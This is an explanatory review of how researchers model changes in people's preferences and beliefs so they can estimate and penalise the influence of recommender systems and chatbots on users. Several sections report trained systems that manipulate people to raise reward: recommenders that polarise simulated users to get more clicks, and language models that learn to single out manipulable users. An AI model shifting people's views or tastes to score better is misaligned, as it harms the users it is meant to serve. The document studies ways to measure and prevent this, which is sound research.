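# Models of Human Preference and Belief Change for Estimating the Influence of AI Systems

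## Why penalising induced change requires a model of the person

Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products a person sees, and chatbots can both change their users. Someone who follows a video feed for a year may develop new tastes, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day may form new opinions. Some AI researchers propose measuring how much a system changes its users and subtracting that amount from the score the system learns to maximise. This requires comparing how users changed with how they would have changed without the system. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers try to estimate it with models of preference and belief change, which predict how a person's wants and opinions develop given what the person reads, watches or hears.

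Even with a good experiment, it is hard to decide how much of a change the system caused. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of the social network X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using it produced no comparable movement back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. So "this user without the algorithm" can mean either someone who never had the algorithm or someone whose account is still shaped by it.

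The same difficulty arises with chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked on weekdays for four weeks to versions of a language model that the researchers had made warmer or colder. At the end, desire for future AI companionship was 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale among users of the warm versions than among users of the cold ones. Users of the warm versions also believed somewhat more strongly that AI is conscious. But sadness at the end of a conversation rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise among users of the warm versions to those versions, even though users of the cold versions grew sadder too.

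Random assignment solves this only for average effects, and only for policies that someone has already tried on people. A penalty requires an estimate of the change that a system still in training would cause, often in one particular user, so the estimate has to come from a model of the person.

### The penalised objective

A preference here means how much a person values an option. It can't be observed directly, so a model infers it from choices or answers to questions. A belief is how likely a person thinks a claim is, or how far they agree with it in studies that measure agreement. Both are part of the person's internal state, which is everything about them, including habits, that determines their later behaviour. A policy is the rule a system uses to decide what to show or say next. The baseline is how the person's preferences or beliefs would develop under a stated alternative to that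 policy. The induced shift is the difference between the person's state under the policy and under the baseline. A penalty lowers the system's objective in proportion to the estimated shift.

Put together, these terms give the objective

E[ Σ r(t) ] − β · E[ Σ d( u^π(t), u^0(t) ) ]

where r(t) is the ordinary reward at step t (clicks, say, or ratings), u^π(t) is the person's state under the policy π, u^0(t) is their state under the baseline, d is a measure of distance, and β sets the price of a unit of shift. E stands for the expected value, since neither people nor systems behave the same way every time.

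*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed this form of penalty for agents that damage their surroundings while doing a task. A well-chosen penalty weight β stops such an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, while still letting it break eggs to make an omelette. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to the users of a recommender. Its distance compares the value of the items a person picked under the policy according to two sets of preferences, those the policy produced and those the person would otherwise have had (in one version, under a recommender that picks at random). The distance is large when only the altered person would enjoy the items.

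A designer can also cap induced change instead of penalising it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) admits a policy only if its total divergence from the baseline stays within a fixed limit and no single step exceeds a maximum. The paper measures divergence between expected preferences, so a feed that is equally likely to push a person to either political extreme has zero measured influence, because the person's expected leaning stays the same. A distance between whole distributions of outcomes would detect the change.

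The choice of baseline also creates incentives, and Krakovna and colleagues worked through several. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by preventing changes that would have happened anyway. A system penalised this way would have a reason to keep a teenager's tastes from maturing. If the baseline is the course of events in which the agent never acts, the agent may earn its reward and then undo the good it did. In their example, it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to break, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, a health assistant might earn its reward when a user stops smoking and then be penalised for every day without a relapse. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives, but it misses delayed effects unless someone also simulates what follows from each option.

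Whatever the baseline, calculating the penalty requires three estimates. The first is the person's present state, which the system has to infer. The second is how that state would change under the policy, which can't be observed before deployment. The third is how it would change under the baseline, which can never be observed for a user who gets the policy.

### A worked example

Let u be a person's leaning on some issue, with 0 as neutral, and let x be the position of the content they see. At each step the person closes a fixed share a of the gap between the two:

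u(t+1) = u(t) + a(x − u(t))

This rule is a dynamics model, which predicts a person's next internal state from the current one and what the person sees. Suppose a = 0.1 and u(0) = 0. If the policy always shows content at x = 1, the person's leaning after t steps is 1 − 0.9^t, or 0.651 after ten steps. If the alternative is a feed that always shows content at x = 0.2, the leaning still reaches 0.130 after ten steps. The induced shift is therefore 0.521, and a fifth of the movement under the policy would have happened anyway.

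Other reasonable definitions give different numbers for the same ten steps. The shift is 0.651 when measured from the starting state. The distance from the baseline, summed over all ten steps as in the objective above, is 3.31. Each action shifts the person by 0.08 when compared with a single step of the alternative feed. The same value of β can therefore penalise change heavily under one definition and negligibly under another.

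In this example, the present state cancels out of the induced shift. Two people with different values of u(0) who see the same content end up equally far from their baselines, because the rule is linear and a is the same for everyone. This no longer holds if the policy picks content to suit the person, as recommenders do, or if people with strong leanings move more slowly than people without them. The induced shift always depends on the rate a, so an error in a causes an error in the penalty.

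### Why a system can gain by changing its users

This influence matters largely because training can reinforce it. A system that maximises reward over many steps can earn more by changing users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them click more reliably. Moving a user towards such a taste may reduce clicks today but increase them later. A system that maximises only today's clicks has no incentive to give them up for later ones.

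*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a small simulated example of this. A recommender showed 30 political articles, one at a time, to one of five simulated users. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. By assumption, seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 expected clicks at first, but once the user reaches the ceiling, each left-wing article yields 0.35 more expected clicks than it did at the start. The algorithm learned to exploit this. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side and most of the second quarter to show them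 the other side's articles, and then got more clicks because of the polarisation it had caused. The centrist was the only user it did not polarise.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues measured what users lose when a recommender is trained for long-term engagement. That recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one trained to look only one step ahead. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations were worth −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted system. Adding a penalty to the long-term recommender's objective lowered its engagement to 5.28 and raised the value of its recommendations, by the same initial preferences, to 6.21. In this run, the system trained on the true rules governing the simulated users, and the researchers had designed those users so that manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that an incentive to manipulate can exist and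 that a penalty can counter it when the model of the person is right, but they don't show how strong the incentive is on a real platform.

The problem can also arise without a long horizon or a feed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users and found that the models learned to single out manipulable users even when they made up only 2% of the total. One alternative to a penalty is to design the objective so that the system gets no reward for changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, did this in a simulated recommender and removed the incentive to manipulate. But their experiment also showed that a system with no incentive to change people can still do harm when its environment is unstable.

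### When the reward function itself changes

The standard mathematical model of a learning agent, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change states, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ of the person, meaning whatever affects how they judge events. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ together, so an action can alter both. The paper defines a policy as influencing the person if the possible paths of θ have different probabilities under that policy than under a policy of doing nothing.

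Their simplest case concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates this content at −100 before the change and +100 after it. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, so converting him is optimal over three or more steps. They also prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions, where the change is irreversible and the outcome of each action is certain. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, influence is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon.

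Shortening the system's planning horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait increases engagement immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. The remaining option is to decide whose judgement the system should serve, and Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to that question.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
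|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence passes if the final self approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
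| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and influence away from it can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none worse off than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

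Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be of much use. The penalised objective has the same problem. If r(t) is the person's judgement at the time, setting β to zero gives real-time reward, and raising β without limit gives the constrained version, provided d captures every difference between the two courses. The choice of β therefore determines how much of each fault the objective has.

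The counterexamples are toy problems, which prove that each objective can fail but don't establish how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function R_θ and exactly how θ changes. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of the person. In practice, a designer faces the ethical difficulty and also lacks this knowledge.

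### What the model is tracking

"Preference" can also refer to different things. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity (longer-term commitments tied to how a person sees themselves) and abstract values. They object that the dynamic-reward model has no such layers, and one of the model's own examples supports their objection. Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. In a model with a single θ, her preferences have changed. In a layered model they may not have changed, because she may have had both the craving and the commitment from the start and expressed them at different times. Whether anyone induced a shift in Alice depends on which layer u represents.

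Kanwal and Tran also model beliefs and preferences as separate hidden states that affect each other. They report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the mistake changes the preference. A penalty based only on preference change would apply to a tutoring system that corrected the mistake just as it would to one that manipulated the student.

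Measured shifts differ by layer too. In the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. That gap shrank to 4 points over the month, while the wish for future companionship grew. A model fitted to the engagement ratings would therefore show the warm chatbot's influence weakening, while one fitted to the wish for companionship would show it strengthening. On X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed opinions on current issues but not party identification. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its account of the study that political identities may need longer to shift than such an experiment lasts. Over those seven weeks, a penalty on changes in party identification would have been zero, while a penalty on changes in issue opinions would have been based on a shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

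## Learning preference dynamics from interaction logs

Whichever layer of a person a penalty tracks, someone has to predict how that layer changes. Platforms keep interaction logs, which record what a system showed each user and what the user did. For a long time, researchers who simulated the effect of recommenders on preferences made little use of these logs and wrote the rules of preference change by hand. The polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, for instance, follows from a rule that they assumed. Some researchers still do this. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) specified how users' opinions respond to content, proved that users can limit unwanted shifts by consuming less, and illustrated the proof with numerical experiments. Such models show what could happen under their assumptions, but not whether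 real users follow the same rules.

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues proposed learning preference dynamics from interaction logs. They still assume a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice based on a person's current preferences and the available options. This is a much weaker assumption than in previous work on preference shifts, all of which, as far as they knew, had assumed the full dynamics.

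### From observed choices to hidden preferences

The method represents each item of content as a list of numbers, x, and a person's preferences at step t as another list of the same length, u(t). The item's value to the person is the dot product x·u(t), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, s(t), and the person picks one. Preferences are only part of the person's internal state, z(t).

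This is a hidden Markov model, a sequence of unobserved states in which each state depends on the one before and produces something observable, here the person's choice. The rule for moving from one state to the next is P(z(t+1) | z(t), s(t)), so the next state also depends on the slate. Unlike in the simplest hidden Markov models, this rule differs from step to step, because the recommender picks slates in response to the person's history. This makes the model "non-homogeneous". Given the rule and a person's history, it is possible to calculate exactly how probable each preference is. Carroll and colleagues knew the rule in their simulation, so they used this exact calculation as the benchmark for their learned model.

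For the choice model they used the conditional logit, a standard formula in economics:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · exp(β_c · x·u)

P(s = x) is the share of the slate that items of type x take up, and β_c sets how consistently people pick what they value most. Suppose two items take up equal shares of a slate, and a person values them at 0.8 and 0.2. The person picks the first item 92% of the time with β_c = 4, but only 65% with β_c = 1. The method assumes this formula because inferring preferences from choices while also learning how those preferences change seems too difficult without some such assumption.

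The learned part is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, though this one is tiny, with two layers. It reads the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the person's next preferences. No log contains the true preferences, so the network can't learn by comparing its output with them. Instead, the choice model converts its output into a prediction about something the log does contain:

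P(x(t+1) | history, s(t+1)) = Σ_u P(x(t+1) | u, s(t+1)) · P(u | history)

Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that a user prefers sport and a 30% chance that they prefer news. If sport lovers would pick the sports clip from the next slate 90% of the time and news lovers 20% of the time, the predicted chance of that pick is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made. The network therefore learns preference dynamics only implicitly, and people can't read off an equation for how tastes change as they could with a hand-built model.

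### Predicting a user's course under another policy

Suppose a user has spent some time with the current recommender, and a designer wants to know how a new one would change the user's preferences. The network first estimates the user's next preferences from the real history. The new policy then picks a slate, and the choice model gives the probability of each response. The program samples one response from these probabilities, adds the slate and the response to the history as if they were real, and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. Averaging over many runs gives a distribution of future preferences. The main danger is that the new policy will produce histories unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, which usually come from many different policies, will be varied enough.

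This procedure predicts what would happen if the platform switched policy today. By then, though, the old recommender may already have pushed some users to an extreme. A penalty also needs to know how a user would have developed if they had been under another policy from the start, and no log records that. The method splits the problem between two more networks:

1. The first estimates the user's initial preferences. It learns to predict their first choice from their later slates and choices, and Bayes' rule then combines its output with the evidence from the first choice itself.
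2. The second takes this estimate as an extra input and learns to reproduce the user's actual log. To simulate another policy, the program runs it from the first step with that policy's slates.

The second network receives an estimate of the person's initial preferences but not of the rest of their internal state, such as what they expected the feed to show them.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests another weakness. It studies simulated chatbot users that developers train with labels drawn from whole conversations. Such a label contains information about what the old system did after the point being simulated. In the paper's example, a recommender offers two products equally often. One sells 80% of the time and the other 20%, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. A simulator that relies on the label "made a purchase" still predicts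 50% for a new recommender that always offers the better product, when the true figure is 80%. Tennenholtz and colleagues do not discuss preference shifts, but their argument seems to apply to the second network above. That network estimates initial preferences from the user's whole log, so the old recommender's later choices may affect the simulation of the new one. The exact calculation avoids this because its transition rule does not depend on the estimate.

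### Two baselines and a penalty

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues specify some ways preferences might change over time that they more or less trust, call these "safe shifts", and treat departures from them as suspect. This avoids having to define good or bad preference change, but they admit that it will also penalise some harmless policies.

In the first safe course, the person keeps their initial preferences. The authors call this proposal very crude because it favours systems that keep people's tastes fixed. They call the second course natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a person would undergo with access to all content, the ability to take it in, and full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the method instead uses a recommender that shows random slates.

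A random recommender removes the algorithm's selection, but it still exposes people to whatever the platform stocks. If most of the stock is angry political commentary, so is most of the baseline feed. In the simulation, users' preferences drifted towards one cluster of tastes even under the random recommender, while the engagement-maximising recommender drove them towards another. Kanwal and Tran point out that the appropriate baseline depends on people's culture and stage of development, and that minimal intervention is only sometimes the right one.

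The distance between the course under policy π and a safe course is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ E[ x(t)·u^π(t) − x(t)·u^safe(t) ]

where x(t) is the item the person picked under π. This difference between two valuations of the same picks isn't a distance in the usual sense, because it can be negative, and a positive term at one step can cancel a negative one at another. It also ignores any change that doesn't affect the value of the chosen items. If a feed taught someone to despise opera but never showed them any, D would stay at zero.

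The training objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, one for each baseline, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Write r for the total value of the chosen items by the person's current preferences, r₀ for their value by the initial preferences, and r_n for their value by the natural ones. The objective is then

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_n) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·r + ν₁·r₀ + ν₂·r_n

The penalised recommender therefore maximises a weighted average of three valuations of the same items. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. The person's current preferences would drop out of the objective if ν₁ and ν₂ added up to 1, and the system would gain by choosing items the person currently dislikes if they added up to more than 1.

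During the recommender's training, the learned model simulates the user's response to each slate the recommender tries. At every step, it also estimates the preferences this simulated user would have had under the random recommender. The recommender learns from the resulting scores by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

### What the simulation found

Testing this requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. Each preference and each item was a direction on a circle, and a user valued an item most when its direction matched their preference. Users' preferences started at around 130° and then changed according to a rule adapted from an economic model in which people partly choose their own tastes. Users drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current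 one.

To give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users, the researchers made users' choices more consistent near two points on the circle, with β_c peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. In the two-item example above, a person with β_c = 4 gets an average value of 0.75 from the slate, and a person with β_c = 1 gets 0.59. A recommender can therefore collect more engagement from users by moving them towards 270°.

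The logs held 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of them, the old recommender picked at random from 72 slates, each concentrated around one direction. In the other half, it showed an even spread of all content 80% of the time and one of the 72 slates otherwise. The random baseline shows the same even spread, so about 40% of the logged slates matched it exactly. The logs also contained every slate that the new recommenders could use, so the model only had to generalize to new sequences of those slates. A real platform's logs would rarely cover the alternatives so well.

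On the validation data, the learned model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as the exact calculation. It also closely reproduced the average preference drift of 1,000 users under the random recommender. It was less accurate at estimating how individual users' preferences would have changed under that recommender. The paper attributes this to the approximate estimates of initial preferences and the change of policy.

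They then trained recommenders both on the true simulated users, which they call oracle training, and inside the learned model, as a real platform would have to do. The table gives the results for the long-term recommenders. The "true" rows show each policy's score on the simulated users' real preferences, and the "estimated" rows show the learned model's scores for the same policy.

| Recommender | Scores | Engagement (r) | By initial preferences (r₀) | By natural preferences (r_n) | Sum |
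|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle training, no penalty | True | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| | Estimated | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 8.91 |
| Oracle training, penalty | True | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| | Estimated | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 | 14.87 |
| Trained in learned model, no penalty | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Trained in learned model, penalty | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
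| | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

With oracle training, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. This increase is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was maximising that sum. The roughly 30% drop in engagement is more informative. Without a penalty, the short-sighted recommender's sum was 9.69, so it also shifted users, though less. With the penalty, its sum was 12.90 and its engagement rose slightly, to 6.20.

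Training inside the learned model worked surprisingly well for the penalised recommender, whose true sum was 15.52, close to the 16.05 from oracle training. The learned model's estimates also correctly placed both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. But its estimate for the harmful policy trained inside it was 7.17, more than double the true score of 3.36. The estimates also ranked the two penalised policies in the wrong order, with the one trained inside the learned model slightly ahead.

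Most of the error came from the baseline. For the harmful policy trained in the learned model, estimated engagement was nearly right, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. But the estimated value measured by natural preferences was 1.48 against a true −1.83, which accounts for 3.31 points of the 3.81-point overestimate of the sum. The policy's true shift, measured as the distance D from natural preferences, was 8.23, but the model estimated 5.01. For the unpenalised policy from oracle training, the model estimated a shift of 3.53 when the true shift was 8.58. It overestimated the shifts caused by the two penalised policies, giving 1.54 and 1.37 when the true values were 0.71 and 1.05. So in this experiment the learned model was good enough to tell a manipulative policy from a penalised one, but it underestimated large shifts, which are the most important for a penalty to catch.

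### When the choice model is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the form a model assumes and the process that produced the data. Carroll and colleagues tested its effects by giving their model the wrong values of β_c around the circle, so that it was wrong about how consistently people with different tastes choose. Its predictions of preferences stayed close to the exact calculation but got worse as the error increased. Its predictions of held-out choices also got worse. Because a platform can check predicted choices against real ones, it could use this comparison to pick the better of two choice models.

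This was a mild test, however, because the learned model had the right formula and only its parameter values were wrong. Real users may click on something because it is at the top of the screen or because a friend sent it, and no value of β_c would capture that. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, found that existing choice models recover preferences well only when their assumptions match how users behave. Their own method uses the data to estimate part of the choice model, the random element in how people choose between competing items. It recovered preferences more reliably, which suggests that designers may not always have to fix the whole choice model in advance.

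Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the use of simulated users. Real preference change depends partly on people's beliefs about the world, and a model may need far more data, and more varied data, to learn those beliefs. The simulated users also can't close the app without choosing something, as real users can. Finally, the method defines a preference as whatever explains a choice at a given moment, which may have little to do with what someone wants in the long run.

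One way to avoid the choice model is to predict behaviour and penalise changes in it, but the resulting model contains no preferences. For cases where preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing how people would act in one fixed decision context after living under each policy. Fixing the context matters because people who see different feeds will click on different things even if their tastes are identical.

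### Learned user models on real data

Researchers have since trained user models on real logs at a far larger scale. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked a predicted preference shift against one measured in real people. Most of the new models predict what users will do next without representing preferences separately.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the 2022 design. The researchers trained a language model on logs from a short-video platform to predict, from a user's last 150 interactions, whether the user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a given video. Its average accuracy was 70.25%, compared with 67.21% before this training. They then used a model of this kind to train a smaller recommender, which scored highest in a ten-turn simulation. However, the same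 simulated user both trained the recommender and scored it. The researchers acknowledge that the score measures consistency with the simulator and not real satisfaction, and they ran no test on live users. When they changed five-star ratings in users' histories to one star, predicted interest in related items fell sharply, which shows that the model responds to a changed history but not that it predicts how a feed changes people.

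Even a large log cannot show what people would have done after a slate that nobody showed them, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control*. Their system adjusts slates to steer a user's future consumption towards a chosen mix of genres, so it needs to predict how slates change behaviour. On film ratings and short-video logs, they could check only whether the adjusted slates matched what people went on to consume under the old recommender. They used a simulator to test the steering itself. In the simulator, adding the slate the user had seen to the inputs of a simple linear model cut its prediction error under unfamiliar policies from 0.433 to 0.345. The same information made the predictions of random forests, a more flexible method, worse under unfamiliar policies.

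Other researchers have produced roughly the kinds of prediction that a penalty requires, but without a human comparison. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) describes a transformer that learns from exposure logs and then simulates users' responses to random recommendations, much as the random baseline requires. It does this to generate extra training data for recommenders, not to measure preference shifts. *SimUSER* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated recommender showed 50 language-model agents only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, the agents rated these genres higher and tended to rate very different genres lower. This predicted preference shift resembles people's known tendency to like what they see often, but the paper calls for further validation.

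The best checks against reality use A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to one of two policies. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated shoppers from the logs of 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform, then compared the simulated effect of switching between two ranking policies with the effect the platform had measured in an A/B test. Their best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click-through rate. Two general-purpose language models overestimated the difference, GPT-6-Sol by 58% and GPT-6-Luna by more than 100%. The test covers only one pair of policies, and it measures clicks, which a better ranking can raise without changing anyone's taste.

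*AlignUSER* (2026) used a larger set of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, where the main outcome was the number of pages people visited. Success on one platform may not carry over to another. When Zhao and colleagues ran *AlignUSER* in their own shopping test, it reproduced only 2% of the real effect.

A further problem with models of chatbot users is that the labels for users' hidden states often come from another AI model, so a user model can match them perfectly and still be wrong about people. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had Gemini read real ChatGPT conversations and write down what each user was probably thinking after each answer, including a satisfaction rating. They set some conversations aside for testing and trained simulated users on 238,636 of these descriptions or slightly fewer. Their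 largest simulator's ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.45. The simulators' ratings also matched human judgements better than those of untrained models of the same size, but the humans were judging the chatbot's answers, not what users wanted or believed. *MaxIM* (2026) goes further and treats the internal states of its simulated users as "ground truth", although those states began as a language model's annotations.

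Tennenholtz and colleagues collected conversations between people and shopping assistants with different styles, trained user simulators on nine of the assistants, and compared the simulators with real people on four others. With a very terse assistant, real people wrote 11.7 words per turn, and their rate of negative sentiment was 11.9%. The standard simulator, which relied on labels from whole conversations, produced 25.4 words per turn and 26.8% negative sentiment. A simulator that updated the user's state turn by turn and also received the assistant's instructions produced 11.8 words and 12.2%. Learned dynamics can therefore carry over to a new policy, at least for how people talk. The study did not test whether the simulators could predict an assistant's effect on which products people wanted.

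## What interaction logs cannot tell apart

Suppose a user clicks on 62% of the cooking videos in their feed in January and 73% in March. In a common choice model, the probability of a click is σ(βu), where u is how much the user values cooking videos, β is how consistently they act on that preference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If β was 1 throughout, u rose from 0.5 to 1. But the percentages would be the same if u stayed at 0.5 and β rose from 1 to 2, perhaps because the user stopped scrolling while distracted. The preference shift is 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second, so a penalty for preference shift would be off by its full amount if it were calculated from the wrong case.

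More clicks would not show which model is correct, because they would only make the estimates of the 62% and the 73% more precise. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible log the same probability. A model is identifiable if no other model is observationally equivalent to it, so that enough data could distinguish it from the alternatives.

Economists usually fix β by convention. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that in models of this kind, data determine preferences only up to a choice of zero point and unit. Researchers often set the unit by fixing the amount of randomness in choices, which fixes β. This doesn't affect the ranking of options at one moment, but fixing β at 1 in both January and March means attributing the whole rise in clicks to a change in preference.

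Varied slates help a little, because a general rise in β can't explain clicks that rise for cooking and stay the same for everything else. But consistency can also differ between choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines how to distinguish options that are hard to compare from options that are nearly equal in value, since both lead to erratic choices. In data pooled across people, differences in taste can look like difficult comparisons, and the paper finds that such differences explain the observed patterns well.

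### Other explanations for the same clicks

Several other changes would raise the click rate from 62% to 73%. In this table, β stays at 1 in every row except the second.

| What changed | January | March | Change in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user likes cooking videos more | σ(0.5) | σ(1) | 0.5 |
| The user acts on the preference more consistently | σ(1 × 0.5) | σ(2 × 0.5) | 0 |
| The user was tired of cooking videos and has recovered | σ(1 − 0.5) | σ(1 − 0) | 0 |
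| The user now expects the videos to be better | σ(0.5 + 0) | σ(0.5 + 0.5) | 0 |
| The platform shows the videos higher on the screen | σ(0.5 + 0) | σ(0.5 + 0.5) | 0 |
| The user clicks partly to get more such videos later | σ(0.5 + 0) | σ(0.5 + 0.5) | 0 |

Satiation is tiring of something after having a lot of it. A model that treats satiation as a change of taste will predict a lasting shift when a week's break would have restored the person's interest. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, describe a related problem that economists have studied since the 1980s. When someone keeps choosing the same thing, their earlier choices may have influenced the later ones, or the person may have liked it all along. Their model of Netflix viewing turns each user's history into a current preference state, but the researchers were more interested in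 how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

Choices also depend on what people think is available. Someone may never click on opera because they don't know the platform has any. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes an extreme case in which the available options determine every choice, so preferences cannot be inferred from choices at all. An item's position also affects whether people choose it. According to *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), a common type of click model can separate an item's relevance from the effect of its position only if the same items, or similar ones, have appeared in different positions.

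Some users click strategically. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so only people's beliefs about the algorithm differed. Those told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half of the participants reported strategic behaviour on real platforms, such as ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. This complicates a penalty, because users may click differently under a new policy just because they think it works differently.

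Knowing that users plan ahead would not be enough to correct for this. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that some set of preferences will reproduce people's choices exactly, whatever weight a researcher assumes they put on the future. Separating people's preferences from the weight they put on the future requires more data or further assumptions about what can affect those preferences.

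### Learning how people choose and how they change

Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model, including β, from the logs together with the preference dynamics. They looked at the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard tool for hidden Markov models that estimates both how hidden states change and how they produce observations. They describe the algorithm as assuming linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions, but they expected real users' dynamics to be non-linear, and nobody knows how many dimensions a person's internal state has.

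Even a better algorithm could not tell apart models that predict the same data, a problem called observational equivalence. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that split preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with unobserved circumstances. Suppose a user's score for a dish is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is stable taste and z₂ depends on circumstances. Another model could define its "stable" part as w = z₁ + z₂ and use w alone as the score. Both models would make the same predictions, but w would change with circumstances. Wang and colleagues prove that no amount of data can remove this ambiguity, which they call preference entanglement.

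They remove it by assuming that observed user characteristics determine the distribution of circumstances within a standard family, and that circumstances affect preferences through a polynomial. If these assumptions are right, users vary enough, and a further technical condition holds, the data identify the part that depends on circumstances. Each dimension of that part can still be stretched or compressed. This does not affect the ranking of items, which is their purpose, but it would change a penalty based on the size of a shift, because stretching a dimension changes the size of every shift along it. They also assume that circumstances affect preferences in the same way after deployment as before.

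The most general negative result comes from an older paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). It describes a person as a reward function, which captures what they value, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person values.

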